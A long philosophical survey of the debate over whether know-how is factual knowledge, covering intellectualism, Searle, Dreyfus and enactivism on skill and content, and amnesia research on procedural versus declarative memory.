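The first version of Stanley and Williamson's analysis wrongly implies that the beginner who watches a swimmer already knows how to swim. To exclude her, they add that a swimmer must think of a way of swimming under a practical mode of presentation, where a mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something. In their illustration, John sees a man whose trousers are on fire and does not realise that he is looking at himself in a mirror. He believes that *that man's* trousers are burning but not that *his own* are, although on one theory of propositions these are the same proposition. He would reach for water only if he thought of it in the second way. Similarly, on their analysis, the beginner and the swimmer know the same thing, but only the swimmer thinks of it practically.

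Stanley later built ways of thinking into the facts themselves, following the logician Gottlob Frege. He argues that know-how is not a special case, since the usual theories of knowing the answer to a question also fail to explain what people learn when they learn who someone is. He also suggested a way to exclude the beginner that doesn't rely on practical modes of presentation. The beginner has learned how she could swim after training, whereas know-how concerns how she could swim in her present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample taken from Ephraim Glick, in which Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses the relevant memory but is otherwise physically unchanged. She watches a recording of herself and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the pool.

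Intellectualists therefore have good reason to keep the practical mode of presentation, but many critics find it obscure. John Koethe suspects that it presupposes the know-how it is meant to help explain, because thinking about swimming practically most obviously means thinking about it the way someone who knows how to swim does.

In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick is not persuaded by the smuggling charge as critics have made it so far, but he raises a related difficulty. A pianist can think of a run of notes as "these movements" while her fingers play it, and may later be surprised by a description of exactly which keys she pressed. So she has some special way of thinking of her movements, but she has it because she can play, and she can play because she knows how. Intellectualists need the reverse explanation, that she knows how to play because she thinks of the movements in this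 way. Glick finds no argument for that in Stanley.

Pavese tries to make the idea precise by comparing a practical way of thinking with a computer program. For Frege, the sense of a name is a way of thinking that picks out an object. A program similarly determines an output, by breaking a task into operations that the system can already execute and basic ways of combining them. For example, a machine that can only add and count can multiply 6 by 4 if its program breaks the task into adding 6 to a running total four times. On Pavese's view, a person represents a task practically if they represent it through instructions that they can carry out down to the smallest part, so anyone who represents a task practically has the ability to perform it. The beginner at the poolside can break the crawl into kicking, pulling and breathing, but she cannot yet carry out all of these or combine them.

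This removes the circle if the smallest operations are mere abilities, such as bending a knee, and not further cases of know-how. It also replaces the swimmer's mysterious way of thinking with something more specific. But a Rylean can accept most of it, because a program is a set of instructions, and instructions, like recipes, are neither true nor false. The intellectualist also needs the swimmer to know that following this program is a way for her to swim. If running the program is enough to get her across the pool, it is unclear what that knowledge adds. The best available answer is probably Miriam's case, where someone has a workable set of rules but still needs a fact to connect it with the game.

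### The ski instructor and the light bulb

Intellectualists have their own counterexample to the view that know-how is ability. In it, Pat has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years, and some of his students have won international medals, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright put the case to 190 people in a survey published in 2009, and 81% judged both that Pat knows how to perform the stunts and that he cannot perform them.

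Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, argues that the case does not help them. If Pat fails only because his skis are broken, he still has the ability. If he fails because he has severe arthritis, then no way of doing the stunts is a way for *him* to do them, so he cannot know of any way that it is one. He knows only how one performs the stunts, or how his students could. This general reading of "knows how" differs from the one Stanley and Williamson set out to analyse. The survey result does not count against Barker, because people who had the general reading in mind would also say that Pat knows how. If Barker is right, know-how in the relevant sense requires ability, as Pavese already accepts, but it may involve more than ability.

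The light bulb case threatens intellectualism. In the original version, from Cath's *Knowing How Without Knowing That*, Charlie has never seen the end of a light bulb or the inside of a fitting, and he looks up how to change a bulb in a book. The book's author deliberately filled it with false instructions, but in Charlie's copy alone, a computer error at the printer's replaced the entry on light bulbs with random text that happens to be correct. Charlie's belief about how to change a bulb is true by luck, so it seems not to be knowledge. Cath thinks that Charlie nevertheless knows how to change a bulb, but Farkas denies that he has practical knowledge in her narrower sense.

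Stanley replies that people talk just as loosely about plainly factual knowledge. A teacher hands each child a note with the name of a city on it, and only one note says "Vienna". We might well say that the child with that note knows what the capital of Austria is, although the child is right by luck. J. Adam Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Joshua Shepherd tested how people judge know-how and luck and got mixed results, so Charlie's case is not strong evidence for either side.

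Cath has another example that does not depend on luck. A clown teaches Jodie to juggle on Saturday. She sometimes has false memories of learning things, and she owns a device that detects them almost without fail. On Sunday the device wrongly reports that her memory of the lesson is false and that the method she remembers does not work. Jodie sensibly stops believing that the method is a way for her to juggle. Cath thinks she still knows how to juggle, and this is hard to deny because her skill has not changed. But if she has no belief about how to juggle, she has no factual knowledge of it either.

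### An over-intellectual picture of factual knowledge

An intellectualist can reply that Jodie still believes it. She would deny it if asked, but if she picked up three balls and wanted to keep them in the air, she would do what the clown taught her. Whether this reply works depends on what a belief is.

When ball players catch a ball, their eyes jump ahead to where it is going, although they believe that they watch it the whole way. On a demanding view of belief, which requires people to acknowledge what they believe, the players have no true belief about this part of their method. Like some other philosophers, Stalnaker (2012), in *Intellectualism and the objects of knowledge*, takes a less demanding view, on which to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that proposition and one's other beliefs were true. A player who reliably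 and intentionally catches the ball by a certain method then believes that it is a way for her to catch it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Stalnaker the lesson that intellectualism about know-how may be best understood as anti-intellectualism about knowledge and belief in general. On that reading, someone can know a fact without contemplating it or being able to state it.

This suggestion explains why Ginet's door and the swimmer's stroke seem so alike, and it fits Ryle's remark about the road to Henley. It also makes intellectualism much less surprising, since a critic who says that know-how is a complex disposition may now be agreeing with it. The definition counts a disposition as a belief only if it serves whatever desires the person has. The man who believes that Paris is the capital of France can use this belief to win a quiz or to lose one. Jodie can use the clown's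 lesson to entertain a friend or, by doing the opposite, to fake incompetence. A player's eye movements fit the definition less well if they occur only in catching and she could not use them for anything else. Stalnaker's suggestion therefore works best for the parts of a skill that a person can vary at will.

### Consequences for the five steps

If know-how is knowledge of a proposition, premise 4 is false whenever "ability" means something that is neither true nor false. The conclusion that know-how is about nothing is also false, because the swimmer's knowledge would be about a way of swimming and about herself. If know-how only requires knowledge of a proposition, the result is weaker, because a defender of the argument can still separate knowledge of a fact from a bodily ability that is about nothing, as suggested for the dancer. Bengson and Moffett's view also counts against the conclusion,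 since they think that know-how has a way of acting as its object and involves a conception of it that can be correct or incorrect.

Stalnaker's suggestion allows someone to keep premise 4 and reject premise 3. If believing something is a disposition to act, then some dispositions are true or false, so know-how could be an ability and still have conditions of correctness. The difference between factual knowledge and know-how would then be how widely a person can use what they know and whether they can state it.

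The answer may also differ from case to case. Williams (2007), in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, concludes that only some know-how consists in factual knowledge. This fits the examples fairly well. Miriam lacks a fact and can play once she learns it. Mary, who has forgotten how to swim, learns the relevant fact from the recording but still cannot swim. If Williams is right, the argument fails as a claim about all know-how, but it might still hold for skills like Mary's.

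If Ryle is right, premise 4 of the argument is true in its qualified form, that know-how is an intelligent capacity. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes anti-intellectualism as the view that knowledge does not always aim at forming true representations. Someone who accepts this claim about truth can still hold that the swimmer's know-how is directed at the water and the far wall. To show that the know-how is about nothing, a Rylean would also have to defend premise 1, that a state without conditions of correctness has no object. Ryle's arguments against the intellectualists do not support that premise.

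## Whether skill can be directed at the world without having content

According to premise 1 of the original argument, a state is about something only if it has conditions of correctness. If so, the swimmer's know-how is about the water and the far wall only if it has content. Several philosophers doubt that skills have content, at least of the ordinary kind. John Searle holds that the capacities behind skilled action don't represent anything, but that thoughts need them to have definite content. Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Hubert Dreyfus hold that a skilled body is directed at its situation without representing it. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin say the same of all basic minds, and think that content arises only with language and social practice.

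### Searle's Background

In a passage quoted in *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002), Searle argues that the meaning of a sentence doesn't settle what would count as obeying it. Someone who is asked to cut a cake and runs over it with a lawnmower has not done what he was asked, and neither has someone who is told to cut the grass and stabs it with a knife. Searle denies that the word "cut" is ambiguous. He holds that it has one literal meaning, but that people have different practices for cutting cakes and cutting grass, and these determine what the speaker wants done. If a firm sliced grass into strips for customers who wanted a lawn in a hurry, a gardener there who was told to cut the grass might be right to use a blade. Nobody would know how to obey an order to cut sand, because people have no practice of cutting it.

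Searle uses "conditions of satisfaction" to mean what has to be so for an order to be obeyed, a belief to be true or an intention to be carried out. In his account, these conditions depend on capacities, habits and practices, which he calls the "Background". He distinguishes the Background from the "Network", the other beliefs and desires that a thought may need, which have content of their own. His example in *The Background*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Intentionality*, is a man who intends to run for President of the United States. The man's Network would normally include the belief that the country holds elections and the desire that his party nominate him.

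Searle thinks that Background skills do not function as representations and cannot be reduced to rules, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*. *Social Rules and the Social Background* (Schmitz 2013) collects some of his examples. People take it for granted that a table is solid and would be astonished if it vanished when they touched it, but they don't ordinarily have a belief about it. Nor do they hold the opinion that passers-by are conscious.

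Searle's example of ordering a steak with fried potatoes suggests why these assumptions can't simply be treated as further beliefs. He takes it for granted that the waiter will not deliver the meal to his house or encase it in concrete. He could add this to the order, but the list of such assumptions is endless, and every addition uses words that themselves need interpreting. So it seems understanding must end in capacities that need no interpretation. This resembles Ryle's regress, although Schmitz notes that Searle denies using a regress argument.

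The examples of the cake and the grass show, without a regress, that what counts as obeying an order varies with people's practices. Searle needs something like a regress only to show that these practices are not themselves further content. But the regress shows only that interpretation ends in something that needs no interpretation, which may still have content. For example, the guest's view of the cake might guide his hand without his interpreting it, and it could still be accurate or inaccurate.

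Recanati raises a different problem. Searle extends his claim from sentences to thoughts, so that a belief or intention also has definite conditions of satisfaction only against a Background. We can keep the meaning of "Cut the grass" the same and vary what counts as obeying it. We cannot do this with an intention, because changing its conditions of satisfaction changes its content. An intention to mow the grass and an intention to slice it are different intentions. *Towards a moderate contextualism about meaning* rejects the extension to thoughts for a similar reason.

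The objection does not affect a weaker claim that Searle also makes, that nobody could have the intention at all without the Background. Someone with no experience of knives, food or parties could not intend to cut a cake in the way the guest is meant to. This claim is more plausible. Searle can agree with the original argument that know-how, considered as a capacity, is about nothing, but he would add that the man's belief about Paris has definite content only because the man has a great deal of know-how.

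### Schmitz's dilemma

Schmitz asks how Background capacities show themselves. People usually classify an ability by what someone does when exercising it, so a skill counts as musical because it is exercised in music. Searle instead classifies Background capacities by the brain condition that underlies them, which makes it natural for him to call them non-intentional.

Schmitz thinks this is a mistake. He argues that asking what makes it true that a person in a dreamless sleep knows English is like asking what makes it true that someone is a habitual smoker when she is not smoking. It is true because she smokes regularly and has not given up, and saying so does not describe her brain.

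This suggests that the woman's ability to swim is directed at something even while she is asleep, because it is an ability to do something directed. A glass's fragility is not, because breaking is not about anything. But the ability would then get its directedness from the swimming, which may in turn get it from the woman's perceptions and intentions.

Schmitz then presents Searle with a dilemma. If Background capacities show themselves in intentional performances, such as skiing or holding a conversation, then they are intentional by the usual way of classifying abilities, and it looks wrong to call them anything else. The idea of a Background would also add little to the obvious fact that people can do such things and have brains that enable them to, beyond the negative point that a skier has no store of unconscious rules guiding her down the slope.

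If, instead, intentional performances do not manifest Background capacities, it is unclear what those capacities do beyond supporting other brain processes in some unspecified way. This view also conflicts with Searle's own statement that his intentional behaviour manifests his Background capacities. Steiner (2006), in *Quel Arrière-plan pour l'esprit?*, likewise concludes that the notion, as Searle describes it, cannot explain what he wants it to explain.

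Schmitz's solution, which he also defends in *The background as intentional, conscious, and nonconceptual*, is that Background capacities show themselves in experiences with non-conceptual content. Such content can present the world as being a certain way even to someone who lacks the concepts needed to think that it is. His main example is the sense that a stranger is someone we could cooperate with. Having this sense means being ready to smile, approach and point things out, and being shocked if the stranger growls. A small child can have it, but only someone with the concept of a cooperation partner can think about the stranger in his absence, doubt whether he will help, or wonder whether he would be as good a partner in business as at bridge.

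Schmitz borrows several criteria for non-conceptual content from the philosophy of perception:

- It can persist against a person's beliefs and intentions. A football team may keep getting careless after taking the lead, although the players have resolved not to, much as an optical illusion persists when we know that it is one.
- It depends on the situation. Dancers may command the details of a routine only while they are dancing it together, and have a cruder idea of it when they discuss it afterwards.
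- It has no parts that work like words, and nothing that corresponds to "and", "or" or "all".

He admits the boundary with conceptual content is probably not sharp. He also keeps part of Searle's idea. A team's plan to play a passing move has definite conditions of satisfaction only because the players have practised such moves, and their experience on the pitch supplies detail the plan leaves out.

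If Schmitz is right, premise 3, that an ability has no conditions of correctness, is doubtful. But his dilemma shows at most that Background capacities are intentional. To conclude that they have content, we also need the assumption behind premise 1, that whatever is directed at something has content. Hutto rejects this assumption in *Exposing the background*. He agrees with Schmitz that the bodily capacities in Searle's Background are intentional and with Searle that they have no content.

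### Merleau-Ponty and Dreyfus on skilled coping

The French philosopher Merleau-Ponty, who wrote about how people experience their own bodies, had already argued that a state can be directed without having content. He believed that bodily movement has its own "motor intentionality", which does not depend on representing a goal. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) quotes him: "To move one's body is to aim at things through it."

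One of his examples is a visitor to an art gallery. Each picture has a best distance from which the visitor can take in both the whole and the details. She steps back or forward until she finds it, without having any particular distance in mind. Merleau-Ponty thinks people and higher animals constantly adjust themselves to things in this way, and Dreyfus calls this getting a "maximal grip".

Dreyfus's example is a tennis stroke. A beginner tries to keep her eye on the ball and her racket perpendicular to the court. For an expert absorbed in the game, it is more as if the court, the ball and her running opponent drew her arm into position. She feels that something is not yet right and that her movement is correcting it, but she could not describe or picture the position she is moving towards.

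Dreyfus supports this by describing how adults learn from instruction. A learner driver follows the rule of changing into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. Later he goes by the sound of the engine, which he can learn only from examples because it cannot be described in words. An expert driver on a slip road feels that the car is going too fast and slows down without comparing alternatives. Excellent chess players can spend only five to ten seconds on a move without playing much worse. Dreyfus takes this as evidence that they rely almost entirely on intuition. By one estimate, a master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position.

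He concludes that experience changes how situations look to the expert and what they seem to call for, rather than leaving her with a store of representations. This is a good argument against the view that experts silently consult the beginner's rules. It is less persuasive as an argument against content of every kind, because a situation can look different from how it is. For example, a position that looks weak to a chess master may be strong.

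Dreyfus also has to explain how a player can reach a goal that she doesn't represent. He compares this to the children's game in which one child guides another to a hidden object by saying "hot" or "cold". Only the child giving the clues needs to know where the object is. The comparison therefore raises the question of who gives the clues in skilled action.

Merleau-Ponty answers with an analogy to a soap bubble. A film of soap becomes a sphere because each part of it responds to the forces around it, without a plan of the sphere. Dreyfus adds a theory from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, in which a rabbit's successes and failures in a type of situation change the connections between its neurons. The next time the rabbit is in such a situation, its brain activity tends towards a low-energy state, like a ball rolling into a valley. Dreyfus suggests that the animal, or the tennis player,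 feels this tendency as a pull towards the right position. He allows that the low-energy state is a representation in a very weak sense, since it incorporates past experience and leads to action.

The soap bubble shows that a process can reach a definite result without representing it. But the bubble is not directed at being a sphere, so it is not an example of directedness without content. The tennis player, unlike the bubble, senses whether she is getting closer. But that sense can be wrong. A player who has picked up a bad habit may feel that her swing is improving while it gets worse. If her feeling misleads her about the swing, it has a condition of correctness, and Dreyfus needs to explain why it has no content. He could say that the feeling is a by-product and that only her body's response matters, but then he would need another way to distinguish the player from the bubble.

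### Searle's reply to Dreyfus

Searle and Dreyfus agree that an action has conditions of satisfaction in the minimal sense that it can succeed or fail. On Dreyfus's account of the dispute, Searle also requires that the agent have these conditions in mind as a goal, or at least be able to. Dreyfus denies this and holds that a tennis stroke has "conditions of improvement", which are neither representational nor propositional.

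In *The Phenomenological Illusion* (2005), Searle answers that this is self-contradictory. A condition is always a condition that something is the case, so conditions of improvement are propositional. They are also conditions of satisfaction, because a player can succeed or fail in improving. Searle counts anything that sets conditions of satisfaction as a representation.

He thinks Dreyfus wrongly assumes that whatever is missing from conscious experience does not exist. Walking to the door absent-mindedly feels different from concentrating on every step, but in both cases the person succeeds only if the intention causes the movement. To an expert, a tennis racket may feel like part of the arm, though it has no nerve endings. A skier who does not know what a perfect turn will feel like can still be trying to make a better one.

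Searle and Dreyfus also disagree about what separates acting from being moved. Searle says that a person who raises her arm experiences her intention as causing the movement, while someone whose arm goes up because an electrode is stimulating her brain does not. Dreyfus replies that an absorbed tennis player experiences the situation as causing her movements. He thinks she is still acting because she could stop if she wanted to, whereas the person with the electrode could not.

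Searle's reply succeeds against the claim that skilled coping has no conditions of satisfaction. The rest of the disagreement is partly verbal. Dreyfus denies that the player has an inner state that stands for the final position of her racket and guides her to it. Searle's broad use of "representation" does not commit him to such a state, and he says he does not mean sentences or pictures in the head. His reply also does not show that the player's lasting ability has content. He attributes content to the intention in each stroke, but his theory places the underlying ability in what he calls the Background.

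In *Closing the Gap*, Kelly (2005) finds a conflict in Searle's position. Searle holds elsewhere that a condition belongs to the content of a state only if the person could in principle become conscious of that condition. But he also says that some of the conditions he discovers by logical analysis cannot be consciously experienced. For example, I see a truck only if the truck causes my experience, but I do not see the truck causing it. Kelly suggests that this causal link is a condition for the experience to count as seeing, not part of what the experience presents.

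We can treat the tennis stroke the same way. The player intends to hit a good return, and she can bring that to mind. The exact angle of the racket may decide whether the stroke succeeds without being part of what she intends. On this view, her intention has content, as Searle holds, but most of the fit between the stroke and the situation can come from elsewhere, as Dreyfus holds. The processes that supply the fit may also have content of their own, as defenders of motor representations believe.

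John McDowell disagrees with Dreyfus more deeply. According to *Hubert Dreyfus on practical intelligence*, McDowell holds that experience already involves the same concepts people use when they reflect on their reasons. Schmitz's dancers are a difficulty for this view, since they seem to grasp the routine much more finely while dancing than they can when thinking about it.

### Hutto and Myin: minds without content

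Hutto and Myin are enactivists, who understand cognition as an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. Their version is radical because they deny that basic cognition, including perception, involves any content. In *Radicalizing enactivism* they argue that organisms are sensitive to information without taking in content.

Hutto and Myin argue that the kind of information found in nature is not enough for content. Such information exists wherever two things vary together, as the number of a tree's rings does with its age. If a tree fails to grow a ring in a bad year, the number of rings no longer matches its age, but the tree has not misrepresented anything. So anyone who says that the mind processes informational content has to explain, in terms acceptable to natural science, how states that can be incorrect arise from things that merely vary together. Hutto and Myin call this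 the Hard Problem of Content and believe that nobody has solved it.

Some theories add that a state has content because of what evolution selected it to do. According to a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hutto and Myin reply that biology does not determine what a creature represents its target as. A frog's snapping may have evolved to catch flies, but this does not determine whether the frog represents them as flies, as food or as small dark things.

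In their later work *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin accept a basic kind of directedness without content, which they call "Ur-intentionality". On this view, the swimmer's know-how can be directed at the water without presenting the water as being any particular way. Beliefs such as the man's belief about Paris do have content, but only because people share a language and the practices that go with it.

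The weakest step in the argument is from the failure of existing theories to the absence of content. Miłkowski observes that such arguments can at best rest on a pessimistic induction, which infers from past failures that later attempts will fail too. He also argues that the Hard Problem is just as hard for language, since it is no easier to explain how a sentence comes to have conditions of satisfaction than how a mental state does. Hutto and Myin accept that sentences have content despite the lack of an explanation, so they should not treat that lack as a reason to deny content in perception.

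In *Continuity skepticism in doubt*, Hutto and Satne defend the programme against the charge of incoherence and sketch how content could have arisen without a gap in evolution. Social practice does seem to supply a standard of correctness, which tree rings lack. If a child calls a cow a horse, other people correct her, so she can use the word rightly or wrongly.

But people also correct one another without words. Schmitz describes a child who kicks a ball between two trees until others join in. If one of them picks up the ball and runs with it, the rest may protest or happily copy him. Either way, their reactions establish an acceptable way to play before anyone has stated a rule. Schmitz calls such patterns "proto-normative". If correction by others is enough for content, some wordless skills should have content too; otherwise, Hutto and Myin have to explain what language adds.

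Korbak (2019) argues that content does not need a community. He appeals to unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in examples that nobody has labelled. Korbak believes such learning can produce representations with content, and he uses this to defend the theory that the brain works by predicting its sensory input. Hutto and Myin could reply that the system has only become sensitive to more complicated covariation. To answer them, Korbak needs to show that a failed prediction is an error for the system itself and not merely a mismatch that an observer notices.

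Enactivists often cite Rodney Brooks's mobile robots, which react directly to their surroundings instead of planning with an inner model. In *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a discussion on the Brains blog, one critic grants for the sake of argument that these robots have cognitive capacities without representations, but replies that nothing of great interest follows about the central cases of cognition. Neumann (2026), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, accepts that behaviour-based robots need no representations, but argues that humans do because of the nature of our memory. The argument is most convincing for things that are absent. The man at home cannot respond to Paris itself, so something in him has to stand in for it, whereas the swimmer is in the water and can be guided by it directly.

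### The three positions compared

| | Is skill directed at anything? | Does it have content? | What does contentful thought depend on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | The actions are; the capacity behind them is not | The intention in each action does; the capacity does not | Background capacities that represent nothing |
| Merleau-Ponty and Dreyfus | Yes, at the situation | No | Skilled coping, which continues while a person deliberates |
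| Hutto and Myin | Yes, at things in the environment | No | Language and social practice |

Premise 1 is false if Dreyfus is right, or if Hutto and Myin are, but Searle's view of the Background is compatible with it. All four think that factual thought depends on capacities that have no content. Factual thought could depend on these capacities even if they have non-conceptual content, as Schmitz believes. That would show that conceptual thought depends on skill, but not that content depends on something without content.

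The three positions also set different requirements for an artificial system. For Searle, its states would need conditions of satisfaction that the system could in principle be conscious of, and it would need Background capacities to apply them. In his view, a stored sentence does not qualify, because words get their meaning from the minds of the people who use them. He also thinks that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, like digestion, and that brains cause it.

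On Dreyfus's view, representing a goal belongs to deliberation, which begins when coping breaks down. To represent a goal, a system would therefore first need to cope with a world, and then be able to step back and consider what to do. Dreyfus liked trained networks because they show how past examples can shape a response without being stored or retrieved. But any two things are alike in countless ways, and he thought people notice the same likenesses largely because they have similar bodies and needs. He therefore considered it overwhelmingly unlikely that a network without a body would learn to classify situations as people do. He was too pessimistic about photographs and text, since networks without bodies now handle both well. Their success doesn't show that they have content by his standard, because classifying a photograph is neither coping with a situation nor deliberating about one.

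For Hutto and Myin, a system can have content only if it takes part in practices that distinguish correct from incorrect uses of symbols. An inner state that varied perfectly with some fact would not have content for that reason alone, however useful it was to the system. Language models are a difficult case because they learn from the written products of such practices, and it is disputed whether they also take part in them.

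## What memory research shows about skills and facts

Brain damage can leave people almost unable to remember new facts and events but still able to learn some new skills. Several philosophers infer from this that know-how is a different kind of state from factual knowledge, and some add that know-how has no propositional content. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second.

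### Learning a skill without remembering the lesson

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old assembly-line worker with severe epilepsy, known in research as H.M. Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, a structure important for forming lasting memories. The seizures became far less frequent, but H.M. could no longer remember what he had eaten for breakfast. His intelligence did not suffer. In *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome*, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) give his IQ in 1962 as 118 and his score on a similar memory scale as 64.

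The psychologist Brenda Milner gave H.M. two learning tasks over three days. One was a maze in which he had to choose a direction at 28 points. He never learned it, because he had forgotten the beginning by the time he reached the end. In the other task he had to trace a path around a five-pointed star, keeping between two outlines, while he could see the star and his own hand only in a mirror. People tend to move the wrong way at the points of the star but gradually get better, and H.M. did too, over 30 trials. After the last trial he had no idea that he had ever done the task before.

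Studies of other patients show the same thing. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993), in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, found that people with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people did and could apply the skill to a new pattern. According to Macmillan's textbook illustration of these results, *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, H.M. practised in sessions of seven trials. He still had the skill nearly a year later.

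Tracing a star is a motor skill, but in 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported similar results for reading mirror writing. Their patients had memory loss from injury, Korsakoff's syndrome (a brain disease associated with heavy drinking) or electroconvulsive therapy. The patients learned to read mirror-reversed words as healthy people did, including words that had not come up earlier in the experiment, so they had not just memorised a list. Cohen and Squire compared the result to Ryle's distinction and wrote, in a passage quoted by De Brigard, that the distinction "is honored by the nervous system".

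Semantic dementia is a better test of factual knowledge than amnesia, because H.M. kept most of the facts he had learned before his operation. In semantic dementia, the front parts of the temporal lobes waste away, and people gradually lose the meanings of words and their general knowledge of the world, although they often remember recent events fairly well. Some can still do jigsaw puzzles or play golf when they no longer know what many common words mean. But in *The role of conceptual knowledge in object use* (2000), John Hodges and colleagues found that the less patients knew about a familiar object, the worse they tended to be at using it. They could still work out how to use unfamiliar tools whose shape made the purpose clear. So only some know-how seems to survive the loss of factual knowledge.

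### Double dissociations

H.M.'s success with the star and failure with the maze do not prove that the two tasks depend on different systems. The maze might be harder, in which case a single damaged memory system could be good enough for the star but not for the maze.

To rule out this explanation, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which one patient fails the first task and passes the second, while another does the reverse. Milner and colleagues give an example. In a card-sorting task, patients have to work out from the examiner's responses whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. K.M., who had lost the front of both frontal lobes, kept sorting by the old rule. But when he was shown 12 photographs of faces and had to pick them out of 25 about 90 seconds later, he made only one mistake. H.M. sorted the cards without difficulty but did badly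 with the faces. Since each task was easy for one of the two men, the results can't be explained by one task simply being harder than the other.

In 1996 Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Squire reported a double dissociation between learning a habit and remembering the training. Participants saw combinations of cards with geometric shapes on them, predicted rain or sunshine, and then learned whether they were right. Each card was only a rough guide to the weather, so remembering a particular trial was little help. Across 50 trials, patients with amnesia got better at predicting, but patients with Parkinson's disease did not. Parkinson's disease affects the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. When asked about the training session, the patients with Parkinson's disease answered as well as healthy people, while those with amnesia did very badly.

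This double dissociation is good evidence that the two tasks rely on at least partly different processes. The tasks may still share some processes, since even a single artificial network can lose either of two abilities, depending on where it is damaged. The different processes may also produce the same kind of knowledge. For example, a blind woman can learn an election result from the radio but not from a printed newspaper, and a deaf man can learn it from the newspaper but not from the radio. This is also a double dissociation, but both people learn the same fact.

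### The argument from cognitive science

Charles Wallis, Michael Devitt, Ephraim Glick and Jessica Brown have all used findings like these against intellectualism. De Brigard reconstructs their argument in roughly these steps:

1. If know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, the two are not fundamentally different kinds of mental state.
2. Know-how is procedural memory, or depends on it alone, and factual knowledge is declarative memory, or depends on it alone.
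3. Procedural and declarative memory are separate and independent systems.
4. So know-how and factual knowledge are fundamentally different kinds of mental state.
5. So know-how is not a kind of factual knowledge.

Step 5 follows from steps 1 and 4. Step 4 is supposed to follow from steps 2 and 3, but it also requires the assumption that separate memory systems hold fundamentally different kinds of state. The election result is a reason to be cautious about that assumption. Most published replies are about steps 2 and 3.

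### The instructions H.M. received

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Stanley and Krakauer (2013) point out that someone told H.M. what to do each time he traced. He used that knowledge to start, since he did not remember the task. They conclude that he acquired "motor acuity" rather than a skill. People gain motor acuity when practice makes a chosen movement smoother and less variable. A skill also requires choosing the right movement, and to do that a person has to know at least what to do to begin. A tennis player who had to be told before every match what a racket was would not have the skill of playing tennis.

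Their other evidence comes from a study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park of a patient, D.A., who had severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides. Roy and Park used a children's construction toy to build unfamiliar tools, each for a particular job, such as moving a plastic wheel along a path. They taught D.A. and six healthy people to use them. During training D.A. was about as fast as the others. After a short distraction, the healthy participants could show how to use almost 80% of the tools, but D.A. could not show how to use any.

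In the last of the three sessions, however, Roy and Park put the object that each tool acted on in the correct position before D.A. began. With this cue and no instructions, he used the tools as well as the healthy participants did. His answers about what the tools were for also improved, but his other scores for remembering them did not. De Brigard infers that whatever knowledge got him started was short-lived and probably not declarative memory.

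Schwartz and Drayson raise a different difficulty in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*. H.M. could repeat six or seven digits, so his working memory, which holds a little information for a short time, was intact. He could keep the instructions in mind while he traced the star. But Stanley and Krakauer say that skilled people draw on a large and growing body of knowledge, and working memory cannot hold that much. If such knowledge has to be in long-term declarative memory, and people with amnesia can have skills, then those skills are evidence against Stanley and Krakauer's claim.

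Stanley and Krakauer would answer that people with amnesia have only acuity, not skills, so the dispute is partly about what to call a skill. They are right that H.M. could not have traced the star if nobody had told him to, and this matters for tennis or cooking, where so much depends on choosing what to do. But he did better on the third day than on the first with the same instructions. He had forgotten those instructions overnight, so the improvement came from something else he had retained. Much of what the swimmer gained through practice may be of this kind. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object that Stanley and Krakauer make skill depend on knowledge only by first treating the two as separate.

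### How separate the two systems are

De Brigard mainly disputes premise 3. He went back to the original reports on H.M. and found that both parts of the usual summary, that H.M. could not learn new facts but learned new skills normally, are wrong.

H.M. did learn some facts after his operation. In 1968 he recognised President Kennedy on a half-dollar and said that Kennedy had been assassinated, though the assassination took place ten years after the operation. In a study published in 2004, researchers showed him pairs of names and asked which one belonged to a famous person. He was right for 92% of the people who had become famous before his operation and 88% of those who became famous afterwards. He could also give precise information about 12 people in the second group. The cases of Beth, Jon and Kate are more striking. All three suffered damage to the hippocampus in childhood and could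 hardly remember the events of their lives, but they learned enough facts to complete school.

H.M.'s record with skills was also uneven. In one maze test, he had to find the correct path through a ten-by-ten grid of metal bolts by touching one bolt at a time. Healthy people learned the path in 17 trials on average, with about 92 errors. After 215 trials and 2,877 errors, H.M. still did not know it. When he had to keep a stylus on a moving target, he stopped improving in the fourth session, at about half the level healthy people reached.

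The second half of De Brigard's case is weaker than the first. To get through a maze, a person has to remember which way to go, and H.M. complained while doing Milner's maze that he was having an argument with himself about which way to turn. His failure may show only that mazes test memory for facts as well as skill. Other patients did better than H.M. at following a moving target. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia in 1994 and found that all of them learned the task normally. De Brigard calls the results hard to interpret and says that the report gives no data for a control group, but Tranel and colleagues also tested 66 healthy people. A review, *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome*, describes an earlier experiment in which nine patients with that syndrome learned to follow the target as well as nine healthy people did, although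 it says that results for motor learning in general vary.

In reply to the suggestion that mazes are not a fair test, De Brigard argues that if we count a task as a test of skill only when people with amnesia can pass it, their skills will always look intact. He also cites more recent evidence that the hippocampus contributes to some skill learning. Patients learned probabilities like those in the weather task when feedback came after one second but not when it came after eight, and it would be odd to say that the task tests a skill only when feedback is quick. Sixteen people with transient global amnesia, a temporary loss of memory, were worse than healthy people at learning a sequence of finger taps until they recovered.

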